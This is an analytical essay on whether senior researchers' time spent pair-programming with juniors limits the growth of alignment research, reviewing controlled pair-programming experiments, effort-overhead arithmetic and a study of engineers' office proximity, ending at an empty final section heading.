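# Senior researchers' pairing time as a limit on the growth of alignment research

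## Pairing, other forms of supervision, and why senior time matters

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, and how to tell when they do not. Much of it is experimental. A researcher prompts or trains a language model, measures how it behaves, and tries to work out whether the measurement means what it seems to mean. People mostly learn this by doing it under someone with more experience. Here, a *senior researcher* is someone who can choose research questions, run a project unsupervised and judge whether a result holds. A *junior* still needs supervision to choose, run or check a project. These terms do not depend on age or job title, so a professor who is new to the field may well be a junior.

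The field has many junior researchers and too few senior ones to train them. MATS Research, which runs months-long mentored fellowships for junior researchers, concluded from 23 interviews in late 2025 that this shortage is a major bottleneck for technical organisations.

*Pairing* is the form of supervision that takes the most senior time. Two people work on the same task at the same time, either at one screen or through a screen share. The practice comes from software engineering. According to Williams's *Pair Programming*, people did it sporadically for decades before the Agile movement and Extreme Programming made it prominent in the late 1990s. The *driver* types while the *navigator* watches, comments and helps to steer. They swap roles often, every few minutes according to Agile Alliance's *Pair Programming*, and both have to stay engaged for the session to be useful.

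In *Pair Programming and the Mysterious Role of the Navigator*, Bryant, Romero and du Boulay analysed 24 hours of recorded work by programming pairs at four companies. They sorted nearly 15,000 sentences by level of abstraction, from spelling and syntax up to the customer's real-world problem. More than half had no clear level. In the rest, the driver and the navigator both talked most about chunks of the program, such as what a block of code should do or how a set of tests fits together. These results fit neither of two common textbook descriptions of the navigator, as a proofreader who catches typing errors or as a strategist who thinks about the whole while the driver worries about details. Syntax came up in about 2% of sentences, and the driver raised it almost as often as the navigator did. Bryant and colleagues call the pair a "tag team", two people who hold the same picture of the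 work, so that either can take over.

The study calls for some caution because talk is only a proxy for thought, and two people in conversation may find it hard to speak at different levels. All of these programmers had also paired commercially for at least six months, so the study did not look at experts teaching beginners. Still, it suggests that a senior in a pairing session would hear a good deal of reasoning about why the work at hand should be done a particular way.

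Alignment researchers do pair. The AI company Anthropic tells applicants for a research job that "we love to pair". Hughes and Perez, in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (2025), recommend a screen-sharing tool that lets one researcher take control of another's computer. At ARENA, a training bootcamp, participants spend most of the early days pair programming through set exercises. Both members of these pairs are learners, so the sessions take hardly any senior time, whereas pairing a senior researcher with a junior one takes much more.

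### One hour at a shared screen

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a junior researcher has built a monitor, a language model that reads transcripts of another model's work and flags those that contain sabotage. The monitor is right on 96% of 300 transcripts. The junior researcher is pleased, but the senior researcher expected closer to 75% from a model this small and sits down with them for an hour.

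The junior types, since the junior knows the code. The senior asks what a monitor would score if it flagged everything. The junior counts and finds that 285 of the 300 transcripts contain sabotage, so flagging everything would score 95%. The data file is half sabotage and half honest work, but most of the sabotage is near the top, and the script takes the first 300 rows. The junior shuffles the file, draws another 300 and runs the monitor again, and this time it scores 84%.

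Working alone, the junior would probably stop there, because 84% is a respectable score and the bug is fixed. The senior is still uneasy, so they read ten transcripts of each kind together, and the senior notices that the honest ones are shorter. They swap seats, and the senior writes a crude rule that labels any long transcript as sabotage. The rule scores 81%, so the monitor gets only nine more of the 300 transcripts right than a length check does. They spend the last ten minutes deciding how to generate honest transcripts as long as the sabotage ones, and agree to run nothing else until that is done.

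A checklist would have caught the first problem. One commenter on Hughes and Perez's post lists failing to shuffle a dataset and using a chat model without its official prompt format as common mistakes. The commenter also recommends small, fast runs, partly because they force a researcher to consider "boring reasons for surprising results". The second problem is less likely to be on a checklist. The senior researcher found it because they had a rough idea of what the score should be and kept checking when it became merely good.

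### What a senior sees in a meeting, a document or a review

The usual alternative to pairing is a weekly meeting. On its *Autumn 2026* programme page, MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) recommends that the junior researcher bring slides with plots and tables, a ranked list of next steps and a list of questions to such meetings. The junior researcher also decides what to present, because they have the most context.

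That is a sensible rule, but it is also where the weekly meeting is weakest. Perez warns that one or two missing details about how an experiment ran can make its results impossible to interpret, and that another twelve hours or more may pass before he reads the clarification. In the invented case, the missing detail is the order of the rows, which the junior would have left off the slide because they didn't know it mattered. A good senior might still have caught the first bug in the meeting by asking about the baseline, but it is harder to see how anyone would have caught the length problem from a slide.

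Perez also asks juniors for an update on most working days, covering what they did, what they will do next and what is blocking them. He can skim these quickly and see plans before the junior has spent a week on them, but they include only the decisions that the junior noticed making.

Seniors can also give written comments on a document, which they can read whenever it suits them. A write-up gives them more information because it contains an argument as well as results. Some of the MATS mentors prefer this for detailed feedback between meetings. However, the junior has usually taken out the wrong turns, which are often what a teacher would most like to see.

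In code review, a colleague reads finished code before it joins the shared version. A careful reviewer would have a fair chance of spotting the line that takes the first 300 rows. Hughes and Perez say review has caught many bugs in their projects, and that a single bug can mean rerunning days or weeks of experiments. But they advise against thorough review in "de-risk mode", the quick early phase in which a researcher tries ideas in a notebook. Perez spends about three quarters of his working time in that mode. The advice is probably right for speed, but surprising scores tend to appear first in those notebooks, which nobody reviews. A reviewer also could not have caught the length problem, because the code had nothing wrong with it.

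In a group meeting, several juniors share an hour of the senior's time and can criticise each other's work. But each gets less of the senior's attention, and they leave some things unsaid in front of others. Perez asks every junior to book a private conversation every four weeks, even if they have nothing to discuss, to catch problems that a group discussion might miss.

The table compares these forms of supervision. The weekly meeting figure is based on what MATS mentors commonly offer, and the pairing figure assumes an hour each working day. The other figures are rough guesses that give a sense of scale.

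| Form of supervision | Senior time per junior per week | What the senior sees |
|---|---|---|
| Group meeting | 15 minutes, if four juniors share an hour | Selected results, briefly |
| Comments on a document | 15 to 60 minutes, in weeks with a draft | The argument, after tidying |
| Code review | Up to an hour, in weeks with new core code | The code that the junior kept |
| Weekly meeting | 30 to 60 minutes | Results and plans that the junior chose to present |
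| Pairing | 5 hours | Decisions as the junior makes them, including unnoticed ones |

A senior who sets aside ten hours a week for supervision can therefore meet for an hour with each of ten juniors, or pair daily with two. This comparison slightly understates the value of pairing, because the senior also does some of the project's work during those hours. Supervisors can also combine different forms. The software team at MIT Libraries writes in *Pair programming* that it pairs when someone is stuck on a coding problem or wants to think through ways to build a feature, but finds pairing a poor way to approve a finished change or give an overview of recent work. A review or a meeting suits those jobs better.

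### Judgment that is hard to write down

The main argument for pairing is that senior researchers cannot write down everything they know, so juniors cannot learn it all by reading. Matuschak observes in *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship* that people learn many skills from a book or a video but seldom learn to be a good researcher that way, and that fields of this kind tend to have strong traditions of apprenticeship.

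In *The Apprentice Experiment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) describes "illegible skills", habits so ingrained that the teacher does not think to mention them in a guide or a meeting. A student can still learn them by watching the teacher work, trying the same thing and getting corrected, ideally every day. The senior in the invented case could easily write "be suspicious of high scores", but it is more useful to know that 84% is still too high for this monitor on this task, and the senior might struggle to explain how they can tell. This judgment is hard to develop alone because it can take months to learn whether a question was worth asking, whereas a junior finds out within hours whether a script runs.

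Wentworth tested this on one apprentice, an academic from a business school, with mixed results. They meant to practise on hard problems outside alignment, but he later wrote that the practice never properly got going. He thought he had given the apprentice too much freedom to choose problems. Despite their close contact, he also realised only late that the apprentice lacked a skill he had taken for granted, working from prototypical examples (concrete, typical cases of an abstract idea). Once he had seen this and other gaps, he wrote exercises to address them and used those with later groups of juniors. This complicates the argument, because some illegible skills may stay illegible only until a teacher has watched one student work without them, after which written exercises can do part of the teaching for other students.

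Wentworth also worries that a student may come to rely on the mentor's guidance and never learn to spot mistakes alone. That risk probably depends a lot on how the senior navigates. Telling the junior to "check the row order" fixes one bug. If the senior instead asks what a monitor would score if it flagged everything, the junior has to find the bug and gains a question that also works on the next evaluation.

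Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, supervises differently, spending an hour and a half a week with each pair of juniors. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* (2025), he agrees that research taste (his name for the conceptual skills behind choosing problems and designing experiments) takes a long time to gain, but adds that it takes "very little time to use". A senior can hear a plan and say within minutes that the experiment will not settle the question, so on this view it makes sense to let juniors draw on a senior's taste in short sessions. Nanda has mentored 50 juniors in three years, and all of his recent ones have published a paper at a leading conference.

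That strong record counts against the view that juniors need daily pairing, but it comes from unusual juniors. Nanda picks about eight people per round, after a research task of roughly twelve hours and a five-week trial, and tells applicants that he expects them to work independently. His disagreement with Wentworth is partly about which mistakes do the most damage. A short meeting works well for decisions the junior can describe, but helps much less with decisions the junior never noticed making. How common those are presumably depends on the junior.

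### Three separate questions

Three easily conflated claims each need their own evidence: that pairing is a good way to learn, that seniors should pair more, and that the field is short of seniors and they should therefore pair more.

To test whether pairing helps junior researchers learn, one would compare those who paired with similar juniors who did not, and see which group could work alone sooner and whose results held up.

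Whether pairing is worth the senior's time depends on what else the senior would have done. A senior who spends five hours pairing could instead have held weekly meetings with five other juniors, or spent most of a day on their own research. The junior may gain a great deal from those hours, but the senior might still have done more good by spending them elsewhere.

Whether senior time is what holds the field back depends on the field's other limits. Doubling seniors' hours might not produce much more good research if money or jobs ran out first.

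The scarcer senior hours are, the more an organisation gives up by spending five of them on one person, so scarcity favours pairing only if pairing produces new seniors fast enough to make up for the hours it uses. Suppose that daily pairing takes four more senior hours a week than a weekly meeting, for twelve weeks, or 48 hours in all. If the junior becomes a senior a month earlier as a result, the field gains about 160 senior hours. But if only one such junior in four ever becomes a senior, the expected gain is 40 hours, which is less than the 48 used.

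## What pairing costs in person-hours: the controlled experiments

Two people at one screen use two person-hours for every hour on the clock. If they finish in half the time that one person would have needed, pairing has cost nothing extra. If they take as long as one person, it has doubled the cost of the task. The *effort overhead* is the percentage by which a pair's person-hours exceed those of one person doing the same task:

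effort overhead = 2 × (pair's duration ÷ solo duration) − 1

*Duration* is the elapsed time from the start of the task to the end. *Pair programming productivity* (Lui and Chan, 2006) calls the same quantity "relative effort afforded by pairs" and uses it to compare experiments that seemed to contradict each other.

The best-known estimate is that a pair uses 15% more person-hours than one person working alone. At that rate, the pair finishes in 57.5% of the solo time (2 × 0.575 − 1 = 0.15), so a task that takes one person ten hours would take the pair 5.75 hours, or 11.5 person-hours. In a much larger experiment on professionals, the increase was 84%, which means that the pairs needed 92% of the solo time. Such a pair would finish the same ten-hour task 48 minutes sooner than one person and use 18.4 person-hours.

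John Nosek's 1998 experiment falls in between. Programmers working alone took 42.6 minutes on average and pairs took 30.2, so each pair used 60.4 programmer-minutes, 42% more than a programmer working alone.

*Strengthening the Case for Pair Programming* (Williams, Kessler and colleagues, 2000) says that Nosek's pairs spent 60% more minutes on the task and finished it 40% faster. By the formula, these figures can't both be right. Finishing 40% faster gives an overhead of 20%, and an overhead of 60% means finishing only 20% faster. Perhaps someone read the pairs' 60 minutes as 60%.

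### Where the 15% figure comes from

Nosek recruited 15 full-time system programmers. Five worked alone and ten worked in pairs on a script to check a company database for errors and send a warning email if it found any. Two graders gave the pairs higher marks for readability (2.0 against 1.4, out of 2) and functionality (5.6 against 4.2, out of 6). Every pair outperformed the individuals, which surprised both the managers and the programmers, according to passages from Nosek that Klooster reproduces in *Acm On Collaborative Programming*.

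However, the time limit was 45 minutes and individuals used 42.6 minutes on average, so some probably ran out of time before their script fully worked. If they had continued until it did, the overhead would have been below 42%. With five pairs, one slow or fast programmer could also have changed the result substantially.

The 15% comes from a course at the University of Utah in 1999. Williams and colleagues split 41 advanced students into 13 who worked alone and 14 pairs, with the same mix of grades in both groups, and gave them four assignments over six weeks. The pairs used 60% more person-hours on the first assignment, but the overhead then fell to "a minimum of 15%". Lui and Chan give 15% as the average for the second and third assignments. Data entry problems spoiled the times for the fourth. *The Costs and Benefits of Pair Programming*, by Cockburn and Williams, restated the result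 as "a development-time cost of about 15 percent", which is how people usually repeat it.

So the figure rests on two assignments in one course. The students logged their own hours and worked unsupervised. Lui and Chan point out that nobody knows how closely the pairs stuck to pairing, and that partners who sometimes split up and worked on different parts would have finished much sooner. All 28 paired students had also said they were interested in pairing.

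The 15% may overstate the extra person-hours that pairing takes, because the pairs' programs passed 86% to 94% of the tests and the individuals' passed 70% to 78%. Williams and colleagues argue that the individuals would have needed more hours than the pairs to reach the same standard. That is plausible, but they did not ask the individuals to try. Willing students can probably keep the extra time to about 15% on coursework once they are used to each other.

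### Pooling 18 experiments

In a 2009 meta-analysis, Hannay and colleagues combined 18 experiments, most of them on students. The experiments used different measures of quality and time, so Hannay and colleagues converted each result to a standardised effect size, the difference between pairs and individuals divided by the typical spread among performers. A positive number favours pairs. Their main estimates were 0.33 for quality, 0.54 for duration and −0.52 for effort. If performance follows a bell curve, the average pair would produce better work than about 63% of individuals and finish sooner than about 71%, but use more person-hours than about 70%.

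These estimates come from a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between experiments. That is more plausible here than a fixed-effects model, which treats all the experiments as measurements of one number and gives the large ones more weight, because the tasks and people varied so much. The random-effects model also makes the pooled effort estimate of −0.52 imprecise, and the estimate is not statistically significant. This is not good evidence that pairing takes no extra effort, since pairs would then have to finish in half the solo time, which is a bold claim. Hannay and colleagues found that pairing added much more effort for professionals than for students.

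They also found signs of publication bias: small experiments with results unfavourable to pairing may have gone unpublished. A method called trim-and-fill tries to correct for this by checking whether the small experiments scatter evenly around the pooled estimate. If one side has too few, it adds mirror images of experiments on the other side and recalculates the estimate. With a fixed-effects model, the correction reduces the quality effect to nearly zero. Trim-and-fill is crude, since small experiments could also scatter unevenly because they used different tasks. Still, anyone who accepts pairing's extra hours in exchange for better code should be less confident of that benefit than the headline estimate of 0.33 suggests.

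*Unraveling the code* (Lemos, Silveira and colleagues, 2024) attributes a breakdown by experience to this meta-analysis. In that breakdown, junior pairs improved quality by 73% with 111% more effort, intermediate pairs cut duration by 28% with 43% more effort, and senior pairs spent 83% more effort for no noticeable gain. The same percentages appear in a 2008 lecture by Arisholm, *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, where they describe a single experiment. They should therefore be treated as evidence from one large experiment.

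### One day with 295 consultants

Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, hired 295 professional Java consultants from 29 companies in Norway, Sweden and the UK for a day each. After a training task and a pretest, the consultants made four successive changes to a coffee machine's software, 99 of them working alone and the others in 98 pairs.

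The software came in two designs. In the simple one, most of the decision logic was in a central component. In the complex one, it was spread across many small components, so a programmer had to follow a request through several places to see what it did. Two reviewers independently read more than a thousand solutions to judge whether they were correct. Overall, the pairs used 84% more effort, and the researchers found no general improvement in speed or correctness. These averages combine very different results, as the percentages from Arisholm's lecture show.

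| Pairs compared with individuals | Duration | Effort overhead | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −8% | 84% | +7% |
| Simple design | −20% | 60% | −16% |
| Complex design | +6% | 112% | +48% |
| Juniors, both designs | +5% | 111% | +73% |
| Juniors, complex design | +6% | 112% | +149% |
| Intermediates, both designs | −28% | 43% | +4% |
| Seniors, both designs | −9% | 83% | −8% |

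On the complex design, pairs saved no time but got 48% more of the solutions right. Most of that gain came from juniors. Seniors working in pairs used nearly twice as many person-hours as seniors working alone, with little benefit.

The researchers did not randomly assign participants to work alone or in pairs, and the large sample does not correct for that. The individuals did their day in 2001 and 2002, and the pairs did theirs in 2004 and 2005. The researchers used the pretest to adjust for differences in skill, which helps, but the people the consultancies sent three years later may have differed in other ways.

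The way the researchers formed the pairs matters more for the question of senior time. A manager whose company took part explains in *Research on Pair Programming by Professionals* that the researchers paired people of the same level, juniors with juniors and seniors with seniors. The experiment therefore did not measure a senior pairing with a junior. The 84% is not the overhead of such a pair, and the jump in correctness among juniors did not come from working with a senior. If anything, that jump shows how much two juniors may gain from each other without using any senior time.

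### Why the estimates disagree

Lui and Chan thought the earlier results differed because some programmers had faced a familiar problem and others a new one. To test this, they took 24 part-time master's students with full-time programming jobs and sorted them into eight groups of three by aptitude test scores. In each group, two people paired and one worked alone. Each pair and each solo programmer wrote the same warehouse stock system from scratch four times. A program counted as finished when it passed all 50 tests, which kept quality roughly constant.

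In the first round, the individuals took 637 minutes on average and the pairs about 410, so pairing used 29% more person-time. This overhead rose to 57%, 69% and 91% in the next three rounds, and by the fourth attempt a second person saved almost no time. Lui and Chan suggest that a partner has little to add when the driver already knows what to type, and may slow the work by pointing out typing errors.

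They describe this as a comparison of novices with experts, which stretches the result, because someone who has written one program four times is an expert only in that program. They varied familiarity with the task, and that fits some of the other estimates. Nawrocki's students in 2001 wrote simple programs, such as one that finds the mean and standard deviation of a list of numbers. On the first three, the pairs took as long as the individuals, an overhead of 100% in person-hours.

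Lui and Chan conclude that pairs do best on challenging problems. But the consultants' overhead in hours was higher on the complex design (112%) than on the simple one (60%). A hard task is not necessarily new, and difficulty and novelty may affect a pair differently. Most experiments in alignment research are fairly new to whoever runs them, which would put them nearer the first round than the fourth. Some of the surrounding work is routine, such as loading a dataset or plotting results in the usual way, and pairing on that probably wastes one person's time.

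The small samples also explain a good deal of the variation. Lui and Chan reported the times for each group, and in the first round alone the overhead ranged from 6% to 67%, even though the groups did the same task to the same standard and had similar test scores.

Gómez (2016), in *An empirical study on the impact of IDE tool support*, also lists the individual times. He compared eight pairs of Mexican students with eight students working alone, after two training sessions to get the pairs used to working together. On the first program, which encoded and decoded text, the pairs averaged 45 minutes and the individuals 66.5, an overhead of 35% in person-hours. But one individual took 147 minutes, and without that student the solo average falls to 55 minutes and the overhead rises to 64%. Gómez also describes an earlier trial with seven pairs and seven individuals, where the overhead was about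 44%.

Researchers have also counted different things as finished work. The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Experiment | People | When the work counted | Effort overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nosek | 5 pairs and 5 individuals, professionals | After 45 minutes at most | 42% |
| Williams and colleagues | 14 pairs and 13 individuals, students | When handed in, even if some tests failed | 60%, then 15% |
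| Nawrocki | 5 pairs and 5 individuals, students | When every test passed | 100%, then 63% |
| Lui and Chan | 8 pairs and 8 individuals, working programmers | When every test passed | 29%, rising to 91% |
| Gómez | 8 pairs and 8 individuals, students | When the program met its specification | 35% on the first program |
| Arisholm and colleagues | 98 pairs and 99 individuals, professionals | When the solution was correct | 84% |

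In the experiments by Nosek and by Williams and colleagues, programmers working alone handed in worse programs than pairs did, so the results probably overstate the extra person-hours pairing takes for work of the same quality.

Arisholm and colleagues reported the effort behind correct solutions, but failed attempts take time too. If a failed attempt takes about as long as a successful one, pairs used 2.12 times as much effort per attempt on the complex design. They succeeded 1.48 times as often, so each correct solution took them about 43% more effort than it took individuals. Junior pairs succeeded 2.49 times as often as junior individuals on that design, so at the same effort ratio, each correct solution took them about 15% less effort. Pairing can therefore save effort despite a 112% overhead per attempt, provided that somebody would otherwise have to spend time dealing with the failures.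 That is usually the case in research, where a wrong result may go unnoticed for months.

The difference between students and professionals is harder to isolate. Nosek's professionals had half the overhead of the Norwegian, Swedish and British consultants, and Nawrocki's students had more than either group. The meta-analysis found a larger increase in effort for professionals, but this may be due in large part to the consultants, who far outnumber the other professionals in these trials.

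### Trials since 2020

Few researchers have recently compared pairs with individuals. The newest trial, by Lemos and colleagues, covers small supporting functions that teams often give to beginners. These functions can be more important than they seem. The researchers recall that a fault in 15 lines of date-handling code once stopped tens of thousands of Microsoft's Zune music players for a day.

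Lemos and colleagues had novices and professionals write functions both alone and in a pair, so that they could compare each person's work under both conditions. In both groups, about twice as many pairs as individuals delivered a correct function. They warn that pairing can also increase effort, and they describe the improvement in correctness as a tendency that further research should check. Even so, this design is better than comparing consultants from different years, and the results again suggest that pairing improves correctness but takes more person-hours.

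Most newer studies look at AI partners. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) compares how much people learn from a human partner and from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and *Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?* (2025) follows human and AI partners through a semester of a university course. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), an AI system joins two humans as a third collaborator. Other studies examine how the people in a pair work together. In the first study in *Cognitive Alignment Drives Attention* (2026), eye trackers recorded where 36 pairs looked as they debugged a program, but nobody worked alone, so the study can't provide an estimate of pairing's overhead.

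The classic estimates come from programmers who typed their own code. A coding assistant does much of the familiar typing, where Lui and Chan found a second person least useful. The remaining work is mostly deciding what to build and checking whether it works. Pairing on that work might well have a lower overhead in person-hours, though the assistant would also reduce the hours needed to work alone.

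### Do practised pairs cost less?

Advocates of pairing have a serious objection to the experiment on consultants, which is that the programmers had too little practice at pairing. One commenter on the manager's post wrote that making 300 programmers pair for a day when they are not used to it is nothing like the conditions of a disciplined team. Another wanted such research done with people who know how to pair. The manager replied that the pairs from his own company already knew each other and had received instructions on how to pair, though no formal training. Arisholm and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits might be greater if partners worked together for longer. Among the Utah students, the extra person-hours that pairing took fell from 60% to 15% in a few weeks.

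Vanhanen and Lassenius, in *Effects of Pair Programming at the Development Team Level*, came closer to a fair test. In 2004 they gave five teams of four experienced students at Helsinki University of Technology 400 hours each to build an online casino. Three teams had to pair for all development work, and in the other two, members worked alone. Every team included one student from each quarter of a skill ranking and built the same list of features in the same order.

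Over the whole project, the pairing teams used about 40% more effort for the same amount of working software. Nearly all of the difference arose in the first four features, on which the pairing teams averaged 121 hours and the solo teams 59, an overhead of 107% by the researchers' figures. On the next six, the pairing teams averaged 70 hours and the solo teams 74, so pairing took 5% less time. It also took about four features for everyone in a team to have paired with everyone else.

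This supports the objection, but only weakly. One of the three pairing teams gave up strict pairing halfway through because its members found it inefficient. It had completed the fewest features of any team, and Vanhanen and Lassenius removed it from the analysis, which left two teams on each side of the comparison. One of the two remaining pairing teams finished only ten features, so the 5% saving is based on six features built by two teams. Those teams may also have been quicker on the six features because they had spent twice as long on the groundwork.

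The pairing teams' final software also had more defects, ten in total against the solo teams' four, even though the solo teams had built more features. Vanhanen and Lassenius suspect that the pairs trusted the checking they had done while coding and tested less carefully. Some of the hours the pairs saved on later features may therefore have come from testing less than they should have.

Vanhanen and Lassenius summarise earlier trials with student teams, which found effort differences of −28%, 3% and 9%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and in the trial that found 3%, the students chose whether to pair. Outside pair programming, *A field study of developer pairs* reports that two-person teams were more productive when their members worked independently than when they worked concurrently.

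People's own impressions are not a reliable guide either. Communications of the ACM quotes an advocate named Shaw as saying that teams always judge themselves more productive when they pair. In Helsinki, only two of the eight developers on the pairing teams thought pairing was the better choice for that kind of project, and five preferred solo work.

Practice at pairing probably reduces the overhead, in which case 84% is too high for two people who have paired for months. But partners who know each other well also tend to have done a lot of the same work together, and Lui and Chan's results suggest that a partner adds less as the task becomes familiar, which would raise the overhead again.

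A senior who supervises new juniors also has to start again with each one. In Helsinki, the slow start added about 62 hours to each pairing team's work, or about 15 hours per person. A senior who pairs with a junior for an hour each working day spends 60 hours with them over twelve weeks, so a start that slow would take up a quarter of that time. The loss would probably be smaller for a senior, because the students were also learning how to pair, which a senior has to do only once, and each had three partners to get to know.

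### A senior paired with a junior

None of these experiments deliberately paired senior researchers with junior ones. *Are Two Heads Better than One for Software Development?* (Balijepally and colleagues, 2009) comes closest to predicting how such pairs would perform. Some students programmed in pairs and others alone, and those who worked alone were then randomly grouped into *nominal pairs*. This allowed real pairs to be compared with both the better and the worse member of a nominal pair.

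The real pairs did better than the worse member of a nominal pair and about as well as the better one. Balijepally and colleagues therefore found no "assembly bonus effect" on either easy or hard tasks. Small-group researchers use that term for a team outperforming its best member.

Derek Jones, on the blog *The Shape of Code*, points out that pairs may look better simply because each one draws on two people, which casts doubt on comparisons between a pair and an average individual. If a share *p* of individuals can solve a task, the chance that at least one of two random individuals can solve it is 1 − (1 − *p*)² = *p* × (2 − *p*). A pair that always adopted its better member's answer would then succeed 2 − *p* times as often as an individual. If half of individuals can solve the task, such a pair would produce 50% more correct solutions with no real collaboration, very close to the 48%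 gain that the consultants achieved on the complex design.

By the same formula, a pair can do at most twice as well as an individual, because 2 − *p* can never exceed 2. Junior consultants on the complex design did about two and a half times as well in pairs, so picking the better of two answers can't fully explain their gain. Perhaps they solved problems together that neither would have solved alone. But only about a dozen junior pairs and 15 junior individuals worked on that design, so the excess could also be luck.

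If the students' result carried over to a senior and a junior, the two together would produce roughly what the senior would have produced alone, and the only gain from having the junior there would be what the junior learns. The result may not carry over exactly. The students were stand-ins for entry-level programmers on entry-level tasks, and the gap between two of them was presumably much smaller than the gap between a senior and a junior. A senior who stops to explain things may well do worse than they would alone. A junior who knows the code better than the senior, as in the invented case of the sabotage monitor, may help the pair do better.

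*A Comparison of Pair Versus Solo Programming Under Different Objectives* presents a mathematical model in which pairing makes better use of expertise by joining experts with less skilled partners. This supports mixed pairs, but the result comes from simulated projects, so it does not supply the missing measurement.

When the partners are unequal, the formula also requires choosing whose solo time to use. Suppose a senior could do a task alone in four hours, a junior in ten, and the two of them together in five. The overhead is 150% compared with the senior working alone, but zero compared with the junior working alone, even though pairing takes five hours of the senior's time that the junior would not have needed. Person-hours count both people's time equally, whereas an organisation short of seniors would give senior hours more weight. How much more depends on how many junior hours it would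 give up to gain one senior hour.

Sometimes there is no solo time to compare with. In the case of the monitor, the junior working alone would have stopped after fixing the first bug and never finished the task, so the overhead of pairing over the junior's time can't be calculated. If the senior could have found both problems alone in 40 minutes, the hour they spent together took two person-hours, an overhead of 200% over the senior's solo time.

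## What seniors stop producing when they help juniors

A senior who spends ten hours pairing with a junior has ten fewer hours for work that only a senior can do, such as choosing the next project or noticing that another team's result is wrong. The effort overhead of the junior's task doesn't include that loss, because it counts a senior hour the same as a junior one.

### The price of a senior hour

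The *price of a senior hour*, *p*, is the number of junior hours an organisation would give up to gain one more senior hour. It puts both kinds of time into the same unit:

cost in junior hours = junior hours + *p* × senior hours

Suppose a junior has to build a test of how a model behaves. The junior finishes in ten hours when pairing with a senior. Working alone, the junior takes 25 hours, and the senior then spends two hours reviewing the work.

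| | Pairing | Junior alone, then senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hours | 10 | 25 |
| Senior hours | 10 | 2 |
| Person-hours | 20 | 27 |
| Cost in junior hours if *p* = 4 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 25 + 8 = 33 |
| Cost in junior hours if *p* = 8 | 10 + 80 = 90 | 25 + 16 = 41 |

Pairing on this task takes eight more senior hours and 15 fewer junior hours, which saves seven person-hours in total. But if a senior hour is worth *p* junior hours, pairing takes the equivalent of 8*p* − 15 more junior hours. That is 17 more when *p* is 4 and 49 more when *p* is 8. Pairing saves time by this measure only if *p* is below about 1.9. Above that, other benefits have to make up the difference, for instance if the result is more likely to be right or the junior needs less help next time.

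What seniors give up depends on how much time they spend helping juniors. A senior who helps for one hour a week will presumably skip a meeting they didn't need, but the tenth hour may come out of their own research.

The ratio of senior to junior salaries is probably a poor guide to *p*. If seniors earn twice as much as juniors, the ratio would put *p* at 2, which would shrink the gap in the example to a single junior hour and make the loss from pairing look very small. The ratio would be a fair guide if organisations could hire as many seniors as they liked at the going salary, because they would keep hiring until another senior hour was worth no more than it cost. The MATS interviews suggest that alignment organisations can't do this. When there are no more seniors to hire, *p* can rise far above the pay ratio without any change in pay. The ratio can also overstate *p*, since an employer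 may pay a well-known researcher a great deal simply because a rival would.

It is probably better to ask seniors what they would do with a free hour, and how long a junior would take to do it equally well. If they say four hours, *p* is about 4 for that kind of work. Sometimes they will say that no junior could do it, and then *p* is very high for as long as such work is waiting.

### Engineers who sat near their teammates

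The loss from having seniors help juniors depends on what the seniors would otherwise have produced. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) came close to measuring this among software engineers at a large American online retailer. The figures here come from the paper's June 2026 revision, which follows the firm from 2019 to 2024.

Before an engineer's code went live, colleagues had to review it and comment on it in writing. There were usually two reviewers, one from the engineer's team. In 70% of reviews, the reviewer had been at the firm longer than the engineer who wrote the code. A manager told the researchers that the firm asked senior staff to give reasons for their suggestions, so that reviews would teach as well as catch mistakes.

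Some teams sat together in one building, some were split between two headquarters buildings ten minutes' walk apart, and others had members in other cities or working remotely. Comparing these teams directly would be risky because they did different work. About 90% of engineers on two-building teams built internal tools, for example, compared with 37% on one-building teams.

Emanuel and colleagues therefore used two events that changed how close people sat. The first was the closure of the offices in 2020, when everyone went remote and co-located teams lost a closeness that the two-building teams had never really had. Any extra fall in feedback on the co-located teams is the effect of proximity, provided feedback on both kinds of team would otherwise have changed in the same way. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. The second event was the return to the office, for two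 days a week from 2022 and three days from 2023. By then the headquarters had only one building, so the comparison was between co-located teams and teams with members elsewhere.

The first comparison covers 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments. While the offices were open, engineers on co-located teams received 1.92 more comments on each program (a reviewed change to the code, adding 346 lines on average) than engineers on two-building teams. Closing the offices narrowed that gap by 1.47 comments, or 18.3% of what co-located engineers had been getting. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, which is evidence against the idea that the co-located teams' work simply needed more feedback.

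Women lost 3.71 comments per program and engineers under 29 lost 2.47, both well above the average. About half of the overall loss came from follow-up exchanges, in which the engineer asked a question and the reviewer answered. Sitting a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as working in different cities. Even one distant teammate seemed to reduce feedback among the others, as people who sat in the same building exchanged 14.5% less if one member of their team sat in the other building. The researchers attributed this to teams holding the whole meeting by video whenever one person couldn't attend in person.

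Records of code quality begin only in December 2020, so the evidence on quality comes from the return to the office. Under the three-day rule, engineers on co-located teams were 1.4 percentage points less likely than those on distributed teams to introduce a bug serious enough that the firm immediately undid the whole change. This normally happened to about 3.5% of programs. They were also 2.2 points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months, a sign of poor or misdirected work. For engineers with less than 16 months at the firm, the reductions were about twice as large, at 2.7 points for bugs and 5.5 for deleted files, though the second estimate is imprecise. Older and longer-serving engineers improved little.

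The benefits also seem to have lasted. During the closures, when everyone was remote and got similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had previously sat with their teams were 3.1 points less likely to introduce bugs and 2.4 points less likely to write code that was soon discarded. Nearby colleagues could no longer catch their mistakes, so these engineers seem to have learned to make fewer. This evidence is weaker than the rest, though, because nobody knows how good their code was before the closures. The researchers could only adjust for age, time at the firm and type of work. Among engineers who were by then on the same team, the difference in discarded code persisted, but the difference in bugs shrank to 1.8 points, which could be chance.

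### What the experienced engineers gave up

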